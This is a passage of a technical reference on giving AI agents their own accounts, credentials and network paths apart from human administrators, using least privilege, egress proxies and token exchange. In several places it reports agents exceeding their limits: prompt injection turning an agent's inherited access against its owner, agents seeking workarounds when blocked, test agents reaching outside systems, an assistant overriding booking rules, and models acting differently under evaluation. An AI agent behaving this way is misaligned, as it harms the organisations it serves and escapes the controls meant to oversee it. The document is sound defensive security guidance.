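# Separating the network permissions of AI agents from those of human administrators on shared infrastructure

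## How agents and administrators come to share network access

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as running a command or calling an online service, and carries them out through tools. Many agents run on a shared host, a physical or virtual machine that administrators also log in to. Administrators are people who log in interactively to run or repair machines, and they usually have wide network access because their job consists largely of reaching other machines. Separating the two sets of network permissions means giving the agent its own account, credentials and outbound connections, so that what it can reach depends on its task and not on who started it. This applies least privilege, an old rule of computer security that each program and user should hold only the permissions its task needs.

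By default, AI agents and human administrators on shared infrastructure do not have separate network permissions. They share access because of ordinary operating system features that are decades older than AI agents, and this happens even when nobody makes a mistake.

### The agent's loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as AI models working with computer systems on a person's behalf by repeatedly calling tools in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's machine. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it over the network to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running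 a command to list the files in a directory. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The model usually runs on a different machine, so the agent needs at least one outbound connection to function. The agent's commands run locally. For example, Codex's default shell tool starts new programs on the user's machine. The model only produces text. Apart from a few tools that the model provider runs on its own servers, such as web search, every connection that results from that text comes from an ordinary program on the host, subject to the same permission checks as any other program there.

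Nobody can list an agent's network connections in advance. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, explains that the agent picks its tools and their arguments at run time, and that each result goes back into the model's context, where it can influence the next choice. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, count this freedom among the main benefits of coding agents. An agent working unsupervised can install a missing package, look up an unfamiliar command on the internet and fix its own errors before it returns to the user. Coding agents can therefore rarely be cut off from the network entirely.

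### Processes, accounts and connections

On Linux, every process (a running program) has the number of a user account attached to it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, uses that number and those of the account's groups to decide which files and other shared resources the process may use. An account can belong to a person or a program, and the kernel treats both the same way. Root, account 0, bypasses most of these checks. A container is a set of processes with its own restricted view of the machine's files, processes and network. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but containers on one machine share that machine's kernel, as Podala Narasimha notes, so a single kernel flaw can be enough for a process to break out of its container.

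On a network, an address identifies a machine, and a port number identifies a service on that machine. SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote machine, normally uses port 22, and encrypted web traffic uses port 443. People and programs mostly use names instead of addresses, and the domain name system (DNS) translates those names into addresses. A name lookup is itself a small piece of network traffic, usually sent before the main connection opens.

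A firewall permits or refuses connections according to rules about addresses and ports. A firewall on the host itself can also consider which user's process opened the connection, which a firewall elsewhere on the network normally cannot. Under a default-deny policy, the firewall refuses everything that no rule expressly permits. Egress means connections that a process opens outward, whether to the internet or to other internal machines. A proxy receives a program's request and opens the connection to the destination on its behalf. An egress proxy is one that all of an agent's outbound requests must pass through, and it checks each destination against a list of permitted ones, called an allowlist.

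### What an agent inherits from a logged-in shell

Suppose an administrator logs in to a host, connects it to the company's private network, signs in to a cloud provider, and then starts a coding agent from the same terminal. The shell, the program that reads typed commands, creates a new process for the agent. According to the Linux man page *credentials(7)*, that child process receives copies of its parent's user and group numbers. The processes the agent creates for its own commands inherit the numbers in the same way. Unless something changes them, every command the model requests runs under the administrator's account.

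Running an agent under an administrator's account is enough to give it the administrator's permissions. Vyskočil and colleagues write that an agent on a personal laptop has the same access permission as the user, so it can also find and use the user's secrets and logins. GitHub gives a similar caution in its documentation for Copilot CLI, its command-line agent. With automatic approval on, Copilot has the same access to files as the user and can run any shell command that the user can. With approval prompts on, the administrator decides whether a command runs, but an approved command still runs with the administrator's permissions.

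An agent started from an administrator's shell also inherits that shell's environment variables. These are named pieces of text that people often use to supply passwords and access tokens to programs. A child process gets a copy of all its parent's variables, as Linux man-pages' *environ(7)* explains. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent whose environment contains credentials that its task may not require. Every shell command the agent runs can use them. Some agents can limit which variables they pass on. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, a guide to Codex, describes a setting that controls which variables Codex passes to the programs it launches, including a filter for variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. A database password inside a variable called DATABASE_URL would presumably get past that filter.

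An SSH key is a file that proves the administrator's identity to remote machines, and a passphrase often protects it. To avoid typing the passphrase all day, administrators load their keys into a helper called ssh-agent, which has nothing to do with AI and which the rest of this reference calls the key agent. Other programs reach it through a socket, a local endpoint that looks like a file, and they find the socket through an environment variable. The key agent never releases the private key, but it signs login requests for any process that can open the socket. OpenBSD's *ssh-agent(1)* warns that although only the current user has access to the socket, root "or another instance of the same user" can easily abuse it. An AI agent that runs under the administrator's account is another instance of the same user. The passphrase gives no protection once a key is loaded, and loaded keys stay available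 indefinitely unless the administrator sets a time limit. If the administrator logged in from a laptop and forwarded the laptop's key agent to the host, the keys on the laptop are usable from the host too.

Most cloud and cluster logins are stored in files in the administrator's home directory. Amazon's command-line tools read `~/.aws/credentials`. The tool for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, keeps the addresses of its clusters and the means of logging in to them under `~/.kube`. These tools search the usual places automatically, so any other program running under the same account can find the logins just as easily. Codex does this when it uses models hosted by Amazon: if the user names no profile, it follows Amazon's standard search order for credentials. Cloud machines often also have a metadata endpoint, a local address that gives programs the machine's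 details and, in many cases, credentials that belong to the machine rather than to a person.

A VPN is an encrypted link that makes a machine part of a distant private network. Once it is up, the host's routing table directs traffic for that network through it. Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)* lists routing tables and firewall rules as part of a network namespace, which is Linux's unit of network separation. A process started from a shell stays in the shell's namespace unless someone configures it otherwise. So if an agent is started from the administrator's shell, an ordinary VPN connection carries both the agent's and the administrator's traffic, and the agent needs no key or password to use the route.

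*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-ons that give agents new abilities, uses the security term "ambient authority" to describe how an add-on inherits every privilege of the process that hosts it, without anyone authorising the use of each credential separately. The study lists environment variables, configuration files and the host's network connections among the things an add-on inherits.

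The AI agent inherits this access through different mechanisms, so removing one kind of access can leave the others in place. Linux copies environment variables into the agent when it starts. The agent can open key files and sockets later because it runs under the same user ID as their owner. Its access to the VPN route depends only on where it runs. Starting the agent with an empty environment therefore removes only the variables. The agent can still use everything else, including the ssh-agent socket, which current versions of OpenSSH place in the user's home directory by default.

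### Identity, credential and path

A complete separation has to cover identity, credential and path. Identity is who is acting. On the host, this is the account number, and at a remote service it is whatever name the service records. A credential, such as a key, password or token, proves an identity to others. The path is the set of connections a process can make, whatever credentials it holds.

People treat a process's account on its host and its identity on the network as the same thing because the two usually coincide for a person at a keyboard. But the account number has no meaning outside the host. When a process connects to a remote service, the service receives the host's address and whatever credential the process presents, so it can't tell account 1000 from account 2001 if both present the same credential. For example, when a user asks Copilot CLI to propose a code change on GitHub,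 GitHub lists the user as the author, although the agent made the change.

Suppose a team separates only identity. It creates a new account for its agent. One task involves a Kubernetes cluster, so someone copies the administrator's cluster configuration into the agent's home directory. The host's records now distinguish the agent from the administrator, but the cluster's records don't, because the agent connects with the administrator's credential. The agent can therefore change anything on the cluster that the administrator can, and it can still use the VPN route.

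Giving an agent its own credential does not limit what else its account can reach. OpenAI describes a key that authorises only one action on its interface, connecting an agent environment. Code that the agent writes can read this key, and OpenAI advises keeping more powerful keys out of the environment. A narrow key like this is worth having, but if the agent runs under the administrator's account, it can still reach the administrator's SSH keys and the machines that accept them.

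Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox that strictly separates the network path of shell commands from the user's but by default leaves the user's credentials readable. The sandbox itself is off by default as of October 2026. When it is on, a command on Linux runs in a network namespace with no connection to the host's network. The command can reach other machines only through a proxy that checks the name of each destination against a list, which starts empty. But by default it can still read almost every file on the computer that the user can. *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, an earlier version of the documentation, lists `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.ssh/` among these files. Users can block such files, but they have to list them. If the permitted destinations include a code repository, and a readable file holds the administrator's token for it, the command can log in there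 as the administrator. The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Some other programs that Claude Code starts, such as local tool servers, run outside it with the user's full access.

### The running example

The rest of this reference uses one invented set-up. It consists of a single Linux host with three accounts that matter.

| Account | Who or what uses it | Connections it needs |
|---|---|---|
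| 1000 | The administrator | SSH to 400 machines; the cloud console; the secrets store |
| 2001 | The coding agent and every command it starts | The egress proxy on the same host |
| 2002 | The egress proxy | The model service; the code repository; the package mirror |

The cloud console is the website where the administrator creates and deletes cloud machines. The secrets store is a service that holds the company's passwords and keys. The package mirror is an internal copy of public software libraries, where the agent gets the libraries its code needs.

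At the start, nothing separates the agent's network access from the administrator's. The administrator launches the agent from a logged-in shell, so it runs under the administrator's account, user ID 1000. Together the two need 405 destinations, counting the cloud console and the secrets store as one each. The agent needs only 3 of them but can open connections to all 405. It also has a working credential for most of the other 402, because it can reach the socket of the key agent, the program that holds the administrator's login keys.

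In the intended arrangement, when the model requests a package install, the agent runs the install command as account 2001. The command sends the proxy a request containing the name of the package mirror. The proxy finds the name on its allowlist, looks up the address and opens the connection as account 2002. The proxy refuses requests for any of the 400 machines because their names are not on the list. If the command tries to connect directly, the host's firewall refuses the connection because account 2001 may reach only the proxy. The administrator's SSH sessions, which run under account 1000, are unaffected.

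## Why agents should not hold administrators' network permissions

The principle of least privilege dates from when many people first shared single large computers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for such machines, five of which apply directly to an agent and an administrator who share a host.

### Principles from 1975

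"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" applies the principle of least privilege to "every program and every user". The principle limits the damage a program can do through an accident or error, and it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. Least privilege would limit the agent in the running example to its three destinations.

Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for default deny, which they called fail-safe defaults, because mistakes are easier to notice under it. If somebody forgets to allow a destination that the agent needs, the task fails and people soon find out. Under a policy that permits everything by default, forgetting to block a destination causes no failure, so the gap can stay open indefinitely. Permissions inherited from an administrator leave this kind of gap, because the agent does its ordinary work without connecting to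 the 400 machines and nobody notices that it can reach them.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. When the agent and the administrator both run under account 1000, the host's firewall can check every connection but has no basis for treating them differently.

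Under separation of privilege, a protected action needs authorization from two different people or programs, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to allow it. Many software teams apply this principle to their code by requiring someone other than the author to approve each change. If an agent can read the administrator's token for the code repository, it can bypass this check by proposing a change under its own name and approving it under the administrator's.

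The principle of least common mechanism means minimizing what users share and depend on, because each shared part is a possible path between them. When an AI agent runs in an administrator's session, the two share the key agent's socket, the administrator's home directory and the VPN route. Separate accounts and network rules remove the AI agent's access to these. The AI agent and the administrator still share a kernel, which is one reason some teams move agents to a virtual machine.

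### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler there could name a file to receive its debugging output. Staff had also given the compiler permission to write in its own system directory so that it could store usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had no permission to write to the billing file named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

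Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its installation, but could not specify which one applied to each file. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until staff added the extra permission. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both name a file and authorise its use. With capabilities, a program cannot apply one party's permission to a file name that came from another.

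Much like the compiler, an agent in an administrator's shell takes instructions from its task description and whatever it reads along the way, but acts with the authority of the administrator's login. If a sentence in a bug report leads the agent to run a command, the command uses the administrator's credential. Giving the agent its own narrow credential limits the damage such a command can do, though a person with less access than the agent might still get it to act on their behalf.

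### What the NIST standards require

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), turns several of these principles into controls that organisations can adopt and auditors can check. Its least-privilege control, AC-6, covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which include AI agents. NIST tells organisations to consider creating additional accounts where least privilege requires them, such as account 2001 in the running example. Under AC-6, organisations also restrict who may change security settings, including a firewall's filtering rules, so the agent should not be able to edit the rules that confine it.

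Under AC-5, NIST's control on separation of duties, organisations divide sensitive work so that one person cannot abuse a privilege without help. For example, the people who administer access control should not also administer audits. NIST wrote AC-5 about individuals, so applying it to software extends it, but the same reasoning applies, and an agent that can change a machine should not also be able to edit the record of its changes.

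SC-7, on boundary protection, requires organisations to monitor and control network traffic at a system's outer edge and at important internal boundaries. One of its enhancements calls for denying traffic by default. On the shared host, one of those internal boundaries has to be inside the machine, between account 2001 and everything except the proxy.

Zero trust is an approach to security in which no request is trusted merely because of its place on the network. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* calls anything that requests access a "subject", and explicitly includes applications and other non-human entities. Each subject gets access to one resource at a time, for one session, with only the privileges the task needs. NIST compares the older approach to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted, and advises making such trusted areas as small as possible. On a shared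 host, an agent started from an administrator's login gets the administrator's network access without a separate check.

Under zero trust, none of the 400 machines would accept a connection just because it came over the company's VPN. But they would still accept the administrator's key from the agent, so their stricter checks do little to restrain an agent that has no identity of its own.

### What agents add to the risk

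The principle of least privilege is a reason not to run agents under administrators' accounts. It also applies to scripts, which administrators have run under their own accounts for decades. Agents add a further risk because their actions depend partly on text that strangers wrote, while a script does what its author wrote.

Hidden instructions in such text are known as prompt injection. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to an old weakness of computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory, so that data can run as a program. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a log line from a program that an attacker controls. A person who read a log line telling them to delete something would normally recognise it as out of place, but an agent does not reliably distinguish instructions from data. A filter cannot simply strip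 instructions out because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, agents need to pick up new instructions as they work, for instance from a tool's documentation. They analyse eleven attacks on real agent products and list least privilege among the principles violated in cases involving Microsoft Copilot, Devin and Cursor.

Agents can also exceed their limits when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after the company's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, notes that agents often look for a workaround when they cannot complete a task. Anthropic was writing about tests that reward persistence, so this may be less common in everyday work. Still, an administrator whose connection is refused can ask a colleague whether the cause is a fault or a rule. An agent that assumes it is a fault may try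 any other route available, and an administrator's session offers hundreds.

Agents' speed and numbers add to the risk of giving them administrators' permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber security agencies wrote together, warns that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring. Agents can also start further agents, which on a shared host normally inherit the same account. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in a thousand goes wrong. Someone who starts one run a day would expect a bad run about once every three years. A company that starts a thousand runs a day would expect one bad run a day on average, and at least one on about 63% of days if the runs fail independently. But copies of one model that read the same poisoned document could well fail together.

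Administrators and agents also differ in how they can be held accountable. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "principal" for an entity that receives permissions, and treat it as the unit of accountability. A company can question, retrain or dismiss an administrator. It can ask an agent for an explanation but cannot discipline it, and the same prompt may produce different actions next time. A person therefore has to answer for what the agent does, which is fair only if the records show which actions were the agent's. NIST warns that shared accounts carry extra risk because they lack accountability.

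### Counting what a misdirected agent can reach

Suppose the coding agent in the running example reads a hidden instruction in a library's installation notes and starts to act on it. The account the agent runs under greatly affects what it can do next, but not the chance of this happening.

The table is based on two assumptions: the administrator has a working login for every destination, which is the worst case for the inherited session, and the agent's own credential for the code repository lets it propose changes but not approve them.

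| Destination | With the administrator's access | With the agent's own access |
|---|---|---|
| 400 machines | Log in to each and run commands | Nothing |
| Cloud console | Create and delete cloud machines | Nothing |
| Secrets store | Read the company's passwords and keys | Nothing |
| Code repository | Propose and approve changes | Propose changes |
| Package mirror | Download libraries | Download libraries |
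| Model service | Send prompts and receive answers | Send prompts and receive answers |
| Total destinations | 405 | 3 |

Separation removes 402 of the 405 destinations, or just over 99%. If anything, the figure of 405 is too low, because an agent with the administrator's access could reach further systems through the secrets store, which probably holds passwords for systems the administrator rarely visits, or through the 400 machines, each of which has connections of its own. If the administrator's account can act as root on the host, the agent could switch off the firewall too.

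But the count wrongly treats all destinations as equal. The number of machines that a misdirected agent can change might be a better measure. With the administrator's access, the agent can change all 400 directly, but with its own access it can change none unless a person approves a harmful proposal. Now suppose that the company lets the agent approve its own changes, and that an automatic process installs every approved change on all 400 machines. The agent can then change all of them through the repository, even though it still has only three permitted destinations.

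Outside the workplace, an AI assistant has already caused harm through a single permitted destination. On 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. An allowlist could not have prevented these changes, because the task required access to the booking system; only tighter permissions inside that system could have.

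The agent can also leak data through a permitted destination. Podala Narasimha cites an observation, popularized by the programmer Simon Willison, that serious harm usually requires three things in one session: text from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and some way to send data out or change things. With its own account, the agent in the running example can still read public packages and write to the repository, so separation helps mainly by removing sensitive access. The files that account 2001 can read on the host therefore matter as much as its list of destinations, because anything it can read could end up in the repository.

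Finally, the numbers measure what the agent could do if the separation holds. A kernel flaw that let account 2001 become root would undo that separation. A permitted service with wider access could also forward the agent's requests to destinations not on the list, which is known as indirect egress.

### Two objections

Limiting an agent's network permissions reduces expected damage even when the model is well behaved. Expected damage is roughly the chance that an agent goes wrong multiplied by the harm it can then do. A better model lowers the chance, and tighter permissions limit the harm, so a company gains from doing both. An agent that goes wrong a tenth as often and can do a tenth as much harm causes about a hundredth of the expected damage.

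Good average behaviour is also a weak defence against deliberate attack. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. They think training models to resist attacks is worthwhile but rarely enough on its own. A firewall rule, by contrast, allows or blocks the same connection consistently. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that models may behave differently while being evaluated, so test results offer limited reassurance. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its own models "are not perfectly aligned".

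Even a perfectly behaved model would not make it safe to give an agent an administrator's network permissions, because much of what runs under the agent's account is other software. When the agent installs a package, the package's installation script may run with all of the account's permissions. A malicious script could then misuse those permissions, however well the model behaves.

How much weight this argument deserves depends on the setting. Podala Narasimha deliberately assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent, which is sensible for designing limits. But he reports no measurements of how often attacks succeed, so readers can't tell from his work how often those limits will be needed. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A team whose agent can damage only a disposable test machine might reasonably accept looser limits than a team whose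 agent shares a host with the administrator of 400 machines.

Administrators also mistype commands and fall for deceptive emails, so the other objection is that they should face the same limits as agents. The principle of least privilege already applies to administrators. NIST calls for people with access to security functions to use an ordinary account for ordinary work, which limits the damage a mistake can do. The objection is a good argument for reducing administrators' permissions.

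Agents and administrators have different jobs, so they need not have the same permissions. In the running example, the destinations they need do not overlap. A single list that let both of them work would have to contain all 405 destinations, and the agent could again reach every one. A list short enough to be safe for the agent would keep the administrator from repairing anything, and the administrator would then probably turn it off. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about security in general, that people tend to avoid or disable mechanisms that are too burdensome.

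The reply is weaker when the agent's job is administration. An agent that patches all 400 machines needs to reach all 400, so separation will not shorten its list of permitted destinations by much. The company therefore has to rely more on limits within each machine and on human approval. The agent should still have its own identity, so that the logs are accurate and the company can cut it off without locking out the administrator. Its credential can also permit patching without permitting everything else an administrator does.

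### Official guidance and industry practice

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks.

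Several of the recommendations amount to separating agents from administrators. Developers should build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a register of its agents and refuse access to any agent or key not listed. It should check permissions on each request, because an approval given at start-up can go out of date, and use credentials that expire when the job is done. It should also isolate agents in network segments and deny them write access to logs.

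In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, a company gives an agent wide write access to its devices so that it can install security patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The person could not have deleted the logs directly. Hardy's compiler was misused in the same way, though through a file name rather than a request in plain English.

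The agencies also list network egress among the actions that may need human approval, alongside system resets and the deletion of critical records. A person who had to approve every connection an agent opens would soon stop reading the requests. It would be more workable for a person to approve the allowlist and any additions to it, and for the proxy to enforce it.

Companies have begun to make similar changes. Anthropic, for example, reports that its security team began a company-wide effort to harden its defences in early April 2026, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. It said the effort was needed because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that its access controls and monitoring had not been built for, and its infrastructure was growing quickly.

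As part of this programme, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold customer data or the models themselves. It also required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, and retired some services that different parts of the company had shared. These measures closely match the principles from 1975: default deny, least privilege, complete mediation and least common mechanism. Most apply to both people and programs, so they support tighter permissions in general more than special rules for agents.

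For the programme, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic has not published figures on how many attacks or accidents the changes prevented.

The programme did not adequately cover evaluations, particularly those run by outside organisations. Anthropic later acknowledged that for evaluations it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In the July incidents, somebody had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside evaluator's environment. Blocking outbound traffic on Anthropic's own clusters could not have stopped the agents involved, because they were running elsewhere.

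## Giving each agent its own identity and credentials

Moving an agent off an administrator's account takes five steps. A team lists its agents, creates accounts for them, removes the access they inherited, issues narrower credentials, and records who is responsible for each agent and until when. The order matters because a team that starts by issuing new credentials gains little while the agent can still use the old ones.

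### Finding the agents

Few companies have a complete list of their AI agents. Pankit Desai, co-founder of the security company Sequretek, explains in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that employees usually gain, change and lose access through a set process as they join, move and leave. But a developer can create, modify or delete an agent inside an application without involving a central system. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems. Token Security, a security vendor, commissioned the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

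On a shared host, the search can begin with running processes, scheduled jobs and services that start at boot. For each agent, the team should list its account, its credentials and the services it calls. The team should also look up which tokens each service has issued and when they were last used, because an agent that runs once a month will probably not be running when the team checks. In the running example, the first list has one entry, the coding agent, which uses account 1000 and the administrator's SSH keys, cloud login and cluster login.

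### Creating an account and removing inherited access

A team can create an account for each agent or for each class of task. Under Linux's ordinary rules, processes running under the same account can read each other's files and often each other's environment variables, so two agents should share an account only if each could safely have everything the other has. Ten copies of the coding agent that do similar work could all run as account 2001, but an agent that reads customers' complaints should use a different account. Copies that share an account still need separate names at the services they call, or nobody can tell later which copy made a change.

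Account 2001 has its own home directory and no password. The host's service manager, which starts background services, launches the agent under this account with a short, fixed set of environment variables. The table lists each kind of access the agent used to inherit and what removes it.

| Inherited access | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Passwords and tokens in environment variables | Launching the agent from the service manager |
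| Key files, cloud profiles and cluster logins | File permissions that close the administrator's home directory to other accounts |
| The key agent's socket | The new account, since only the socket's owner and root can use it |
| Root access through `sudo` | Leaving account 2001 out of the `sudo` rules and out of powerful groups |
| The VPN route and the metadata endpoint | Network rules; a new account changes neither |

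The `sudo` command lets chosen accounts run programs as root, and membership of certain groups gives an account the same power. On most hosts, for instance, an account in the group that controls Docker, a common container system, can make itself root. Some Linux systems also let every account read users' home directories. The agent's own working folder may contain secrets too, often in a settings file that a developer copied there with the code.

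The team should then replace every credential that the agent could read under its old account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent's saved conversations are also likely to contain copies. In the running example, this means replacing the administrator's SSH key on all 400 machines, which is probably the most tedious part of the procedure.

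NIST acknowledges that some people don't give agents their own identities because running an agent under a local user's account is convenient and many developers prefer to work on their own machines. For agents that stay on those machines, it suggests a hardened program or a tightly controlled container.

### Issuing short-lived credentials

Each of the agent's new credentials should work at only one service, permit only the actions the agent's task needs, and expire soon. An ordinary access key has none of these limits. NIST points out that it also does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains the key can use it.

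A credential copied at a random point in its life will keep working, on average, for half its lifetime, which is six months for a one-year key and half an hour for a one-hour token. A short lifetime does little to restrain the agent itself, which can usually get a new token when the old one expires.

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends checking what is stored alongside a short-lived token. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), he warns that a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens, is "a long-lived secret by another name". He also advises tying each token to the machine or container that requested it, so that a copy won't work elsewhere. One standard for this, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, requires the caller to prove that it holds a private key matching the token. On 15 September,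 NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens.

Alternatively, the agent need not hold the credential. In the running example, the egress proxy could keep the token for the code repository under account 2002 and attach it to the agent's requests. Thakker says a proxy is the only way to keep a key from the agent when a service accepts only static keys. But a proxy that attaches credentials to whatever the agent sends is a confused deputy, so the proxy needs its own rules on which agent may do what. The kernel stops account 2001 from reading account 2002's files, so Thakker's claim that a vault on the agent's host only moves the secret seems too strong here. The claim is true if the agent can become root.

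### Recording an owner and an expiry date

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) treats each agent as a distinct identity with its own lifecycle and accountability. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports on a risk framework from the Kantara Initiative, an identity standards group. The framework lists identities that outlive their agents, unused credentials that attackers can exploit, and "identity drift", in which an agent gains abilities while its permissions stay the same.

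An owner and an expiry date help with all of these. The owner is a named person who decides whether the agent still needs its access and hands over that job before leaving the company. Access ends on the expiry date unless the owner renews it. Ninety days would be a reasonable period for the coding agent, with an earlier review whenever someone gives it a new tool. Linux can store an expiry date for an account, which blocks new logins but may not stop a background service, so the agent's credentials need to expire as well.

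### Workload identity, using SPIFFE

An agent must prove its identity before it can obtain its first short-lived credential. If it uses a password, that password becomes another long-lived secret. Workload identity, an identity issued to a running program, avoids this by relying on facts the machine can observe about the program.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for workload identity, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE consists of a central server and a helper on each machine. Its documentation calls the helper an agent, though it contains no AI model. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a program gets its identity:

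1. An administrator registers the program on the server. The entry pairs a name, such as `spiffe://example.com/coding-agent`, with properties the program must have, such as user ID 2001 and a particular file path.
2. The helper proves which machine it is on. On an Amazon cloud machine, it sends the server an identity document that Amazon issued to that machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon. On other hardware, it can use a key in the machine's security chip or a joining code that works once.
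3. The server gives the helper its own identity and the entries for programs on that machine.
4. The coding agent connects to a local socket and asks for its identity, without presenting a password.
5. The helper asks the kernel which process is calling, looks up that process's properties and compares them with the entries. If they match, it returns the identity document.

Checking these properties is called attestation. The document is usually a short-lived certificate containing the program's name. According to SPIFFE's *Working with SVIDs*, the program also receives a matching private key and a trust bundle, which is a set of certificates for checking other programs' documents.

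When the agent connects to another service that uses SPIFFE, the two sides exchange certificates. The service checks that an authority in its trust bundle signed the agent's certificate, that the certificate is still valid, and that the agent holds the matching private key. These checks establish that the caller is `spiffe://example.com/coding-agent`, but the service still needs its own rules about what that caller may do.

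On a shared host, checking user IDs helps only if the agent has its own account. Even then, an entry that specifies only user ID 2001 also matches every command the agent starts, including a malicious installation script. Adding the file path to the entry excludes most of these commands, but a script running under the same account may still be able to read the agent's private key if the agent has saved it in a file.

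A company with one shared host probably doesn't need SPIRE, because a proxy on that host can get the caller's account from the kernel. SPIRE becomes worthwhile when services on other machines have to verify the agent's identity. Many outside services accept only their own tokens, and for those Thakker recommends combining the two methods by having the proxy verify the agent's identity, obtain a short-lived credential for the call and attach it.

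### Acting for a person without becoming that person

Workload identity establishes which agent is calling, but not whom it is working for. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* warns against solving this by giving the agent a shared administrator account. If an employee asks such an agent for access to a dashboard, the log shows only the account that granted it, so nobody can later find out who wanted the access or whether anyone approved it.

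OAuth 2.0 is a standard under which services accept tokens from an authorization server. An extension called token exchange lets a program trade one token for another. In Podala Narasimha's proposal, a gateway between the agent and its tools exchanges the person's token for a narrower one that names the person as the subject and the agent as the actor. Services would then allow only what both may do.

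Suppose the administrator in the running example asks the coding agent to fix a timeout in the billing software, and the egress proxy is the gateway.

1. The administrator signs in to a web page and submits the task. The page passes the administrator's token to the gateway.
2. The gateway sends that token to the authorization server with proof of the agent's identity. It asks for permission to propose changes in the code repository.
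3. The authorization server checks both and returns a token that works only at the repository and lasts ten minutes. The token's subject is the administrator and its actor is the coding agent.
4. The agent prepares the correction and sends it through the gateway, which attaches the token.
5. The repository checks the token and the permissions of both parties. It accepts the proposal and records that the coding agent made it for the administrator.

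The result depends on who gives the agent the task. Suppose a trainee can give the agent tasks and may read the billing code but not change it.

| Action | Administrator alone | Trainee alone | Agent's own limit | Agent for administrator | Agent for trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Propose a change | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approve a change | Yes | No | No | No | No |

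If a hidden instruction leads the agent to try to approve its own change, the repository rejects the approval, even though the administrator could have approved the change. The trainee cannot use the agent to propose changes either, which prevents the kind of misuse Hardy described.

This arrangement would fail if the agent held the administrator's original token, because it could present that token and skip the exchange. It would also fail if the repository checked only the subject's name, because it would then treat the agent as the administrator. Kubernetes has a related feature, impersonation, which records both identities but, as Podala Narasimha describes it, checks the request against the impersonated person's permissions. An agent impersonating a powerful administrator would therefore have that administrator's permissions, so the rules should restrict whom it may impersonate.

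A token can also be too broad. It may let an agent propose changes to every repository the company has when the task concerns only one. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can limit a token to one action on one resource. An article in Biometric Update recommends that the person confirm that exact action, but warns that the confirmation means nothing if the agent can press the button itself. For riskier requests, it suggests a fingerprint check or something else the agent cannot produce.

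### When an agent should have authority of its own

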